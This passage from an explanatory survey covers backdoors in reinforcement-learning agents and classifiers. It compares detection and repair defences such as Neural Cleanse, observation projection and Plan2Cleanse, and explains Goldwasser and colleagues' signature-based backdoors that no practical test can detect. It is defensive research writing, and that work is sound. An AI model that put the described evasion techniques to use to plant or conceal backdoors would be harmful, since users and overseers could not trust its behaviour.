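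Activation clustering failed when researchers tried it on a Breakout agent. With only 0.025% of the training steps poisoned, the triggered observations were too few to form a group. The agent also appeared to choose the target action for two different reasons in ordinary play, so the clean observations alone split into two groups. Even when triggered observations made up 10% of the sample, they fell into one of these groups. Sorting the observations into three groups did isolate the triggered ones, but the researchers knew this only because they had placed the triggers themselves.

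Neural Cleanse was more successful. It treats each action as a label, and for the agent with a single target action it found a pattern close to the real trigger. Kiourti and colleagues concede that a defender would arguably have recognised the attack, so their general claim that existing defences do not work on agents is too strong. But Neural Cleanse failed on the agent that had learned to act at random when the trigger appears, because that trigger does not force any one action. It produced a different false pattern for each of the game's four actions. Neural Cleanse also needs a list of labels to go through, and there is none when actions are continuous, such as steering angles.

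The TrojAI detector that did best on LavaWorld was designed for agents. It measures how much small changes in each part of an ordinary observation would alter the agent's preferred action and its estimate of the state's value. It doesn't reconstruct a trigger, although the table above lists its results under trigger inversion. Nearby lava counts strongly against moving forward in a clean agent, but this aversion was missing in a backdoored agent, even without the trigger. The detector's AUC was about 0.99 in LavaWorld and 0.98 in the randomised version without any tuning. However, both games involve lava, and the detector learned from agents known to be clean or backdoored.

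### Cleaning what an agent observes

A defender can also leave a backdoored agent unchanged and try to keep the trigger from reaching it. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. The defender collects observations from an environment that contains no triggers and finds the main directions in which they vary. If the columns of a matrix $U$ hold these directions, each at right angles to the others, the agent receives $UU^\top s$ instead of the observation $s$. This keeps the part of the observation that lies in the "safe subspace" formed by those directions and discards the rest. For an observation with an added trigger $\delta$,

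$$UU^\top(s + \delta) = UU^\top s + UU^\top\delta \approx s + UU^\top\delta$$

If the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, the last term is zero and the agent sees almost exactly what it would have seen without the trigger. Bharti and colleagues prove that with enough clean observations, the protected agent performs nearly as well as it would without triggers. The number of clean observations required increases with the size of the observation and rises steeply as the discount factor approaches 1.

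The guarantee depends on where the trigger lies. The trigger in Randomized LavaWorld is a cross made of ordinary lava squares, which also appear in clean observations, so the projection would probably preserve the cross. Rathbun and colleagues evaded this defence with other triggers. The defence also needs clean observations, which a malicious simulator cannot supply.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, instead train a network on about 50,000 steps from a clean environment to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. If the real observation differs too much from the prediction, the agent acts on the prediction. Because a small error in a predicted observation can lead to a very different action, they also train the network so that the agent responds to its predictions as it would to the real observations.

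| Average share of normal performance | Trigger in one step | Trigger in two consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.6% | 4.7% |
| Predictor trained only on observations | 86.6% | 15.0% |
| Predictor also trained on the agent's actions | 101.7% | 95.5% |

The second column is harder because the defender has to predict the second observation from its own prediction of the first. Errors would keep accumulating if the trigger stayed in view, as a sticker or a piece of foam would, so a trigger that appears for only one or two steps is an easy case.

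### Searching for triggers by planning

Cleaning observations does not help against an opponent who triggers a backdoor by moving in a certain way, as in BackdooRL, because every observation is genuine. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats the search for such a trigger as a game in which the defender plays the opponent and tries to make the agent fail. The defender needs a simulator and must be able to run the agent, but doesn't need the agent's weights or any clean data.

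The search looks for the sequence of opponent actions that minimises the agent's return. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method also used in programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a possible sequence of actions. The software extends a branch, simulates how the agent responds, and records how much reward the agent loses. It then spends more time on the branches where the agent lost the most. Because the opponent's actions are continuous, the software sometimes tries a random action and sometimes one close to the most damaging action found so far.

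The researchers tested the search on two races between simulated creatures and on an agent that manages a mobile phone network. The table shows how often each method found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains a second agent to search for triggers.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between ants | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
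| Race between humanoids | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Planning helped most when the backdoor was hard to set off. The search was also quicker, finding a trigger in the humanoid race in an average of 46 simulated steps, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. It found no triggers in clean agents, which is an important check because the search looks for anything that makes an agent fail, and clean agents may have weaknesses too. The researchers acknowledge that the search is not exhaustive and can miss a rare trigger.

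The same planner can protect an agent while it is running. When the opponent's action resembles part of a known trigger, the software simulates several alternatives to the agent's action and uses the best one. In the humanoid race, this raised the backdoored agent's win rate against a triggering opponent from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so some of the improvement probably comes from the extra planning rather than from neutralising the backdoor. In the ant race, the protected agent won 31.3% of the time, less than the 40.3% that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining the agent.

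Protection can be slow. In the races, replacing each action took about 2,000 simulated steps, which a real robot might not have time for. In the phone network, 50 steps were enough and took about 26 milliseconds.

*Plan2Cleanse* also compares methods on two Atari games, where the trigger is a patch. BIRD, which fine-tunes the agent, and the method of Bharti and colleagues both need clean data.

| Defence | Pong, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
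|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.04 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| BIRD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Bharti and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.5 | 22.9 |

The older observation-cleaning method, which used 12,000 clean steps, did best when the trigger was present. It slightly reduced scores in ordinary play because it alters every observation. The planner had no effect on ordinary play because it intervenes only after detecting a trigger.

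### Backdoors that testing cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Their method uses digital signatures, a cryptographic way to prove who sent a message. A malicious trainer adds a hidden check to an ordinary classifier. If certain details of the input form a valid signature on the rest of it, the classifier gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

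Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which the two classifiers differed would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Trigger inversion also fails, because each input needs its own signature and so there is no fixed pattern to find.

Someone who could read the weights might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor even from such a reader in a simpler type of model, which multiplies its input by random numbers in its first layer and trains only the next layer. The trainer draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret structure. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, even with access to the weights and the training data.

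These results are mainly about a malicious trainer, because both constructions require control over how the model is built. A data contributor cannot add a signature check to someone else's network or choose the random numbers on the victim's computer. Ordinary training is also very unlikely to produce a signature check from examples, because signatures are designed to have no easily learned patterns. A backdoor from poisoned data needs a trigger that can be learned in training, such as a sticker or a phrase, which gives a defender a better chance of finding it too, although the theorem does not guarantee success.

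An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that a defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without first detecting it. This is one reason TrojAI turned to repair in its later years.

### What a careful developer can do

Before training, a developer can record where each batch of data came from and verify the files against published hashes. It also helps to set aside a small set of examples gathered in-house, because many of the defences above need clean data, which is much harder to obtain once a model is under suspicion. If the data have labels, the developer can run spectral signatures or activation clustering, but these are unlikely to find a very small number of poisoned examples.

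For an agent, the code that produces experience matters as much as any dataset. The developer can compute rewards in code that the simulator's supplier does not control. The developer can also keep a separate log of observations, actions and rewards and compare it with what the training software received. This comparison could reveal SleeperNets or Q-Incept but not Daze, so the developer also has to inspect the simulator.

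Someone who buys a finished model can check that its architecture matches the published design, and Reese and colleagues consider this check fairly easy. If the model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, comparing its weights with the original's is a quick next step. Trigger inversion or a planning search takes longer but can produce a working trigger, which is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a suspicious score. The developer should test the version that will go into use, since later training can strengthen a backdoor. A clean result does not rule out a malicious trainer, so for a critical system the buyer may need to train the model in-house or choose a trainer very carefully.

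Once the model is in use, the developer can limit the damage from a backdoor that the tests missed. Reese and colleagues recommend filtering inputs and watching for unusual behaviour. A separate controller can block dangerous actions, such as a sudden acceleration towards an obstacle. Storing recent inputs also helps, because after an unexplained failure they may contain the trigger.
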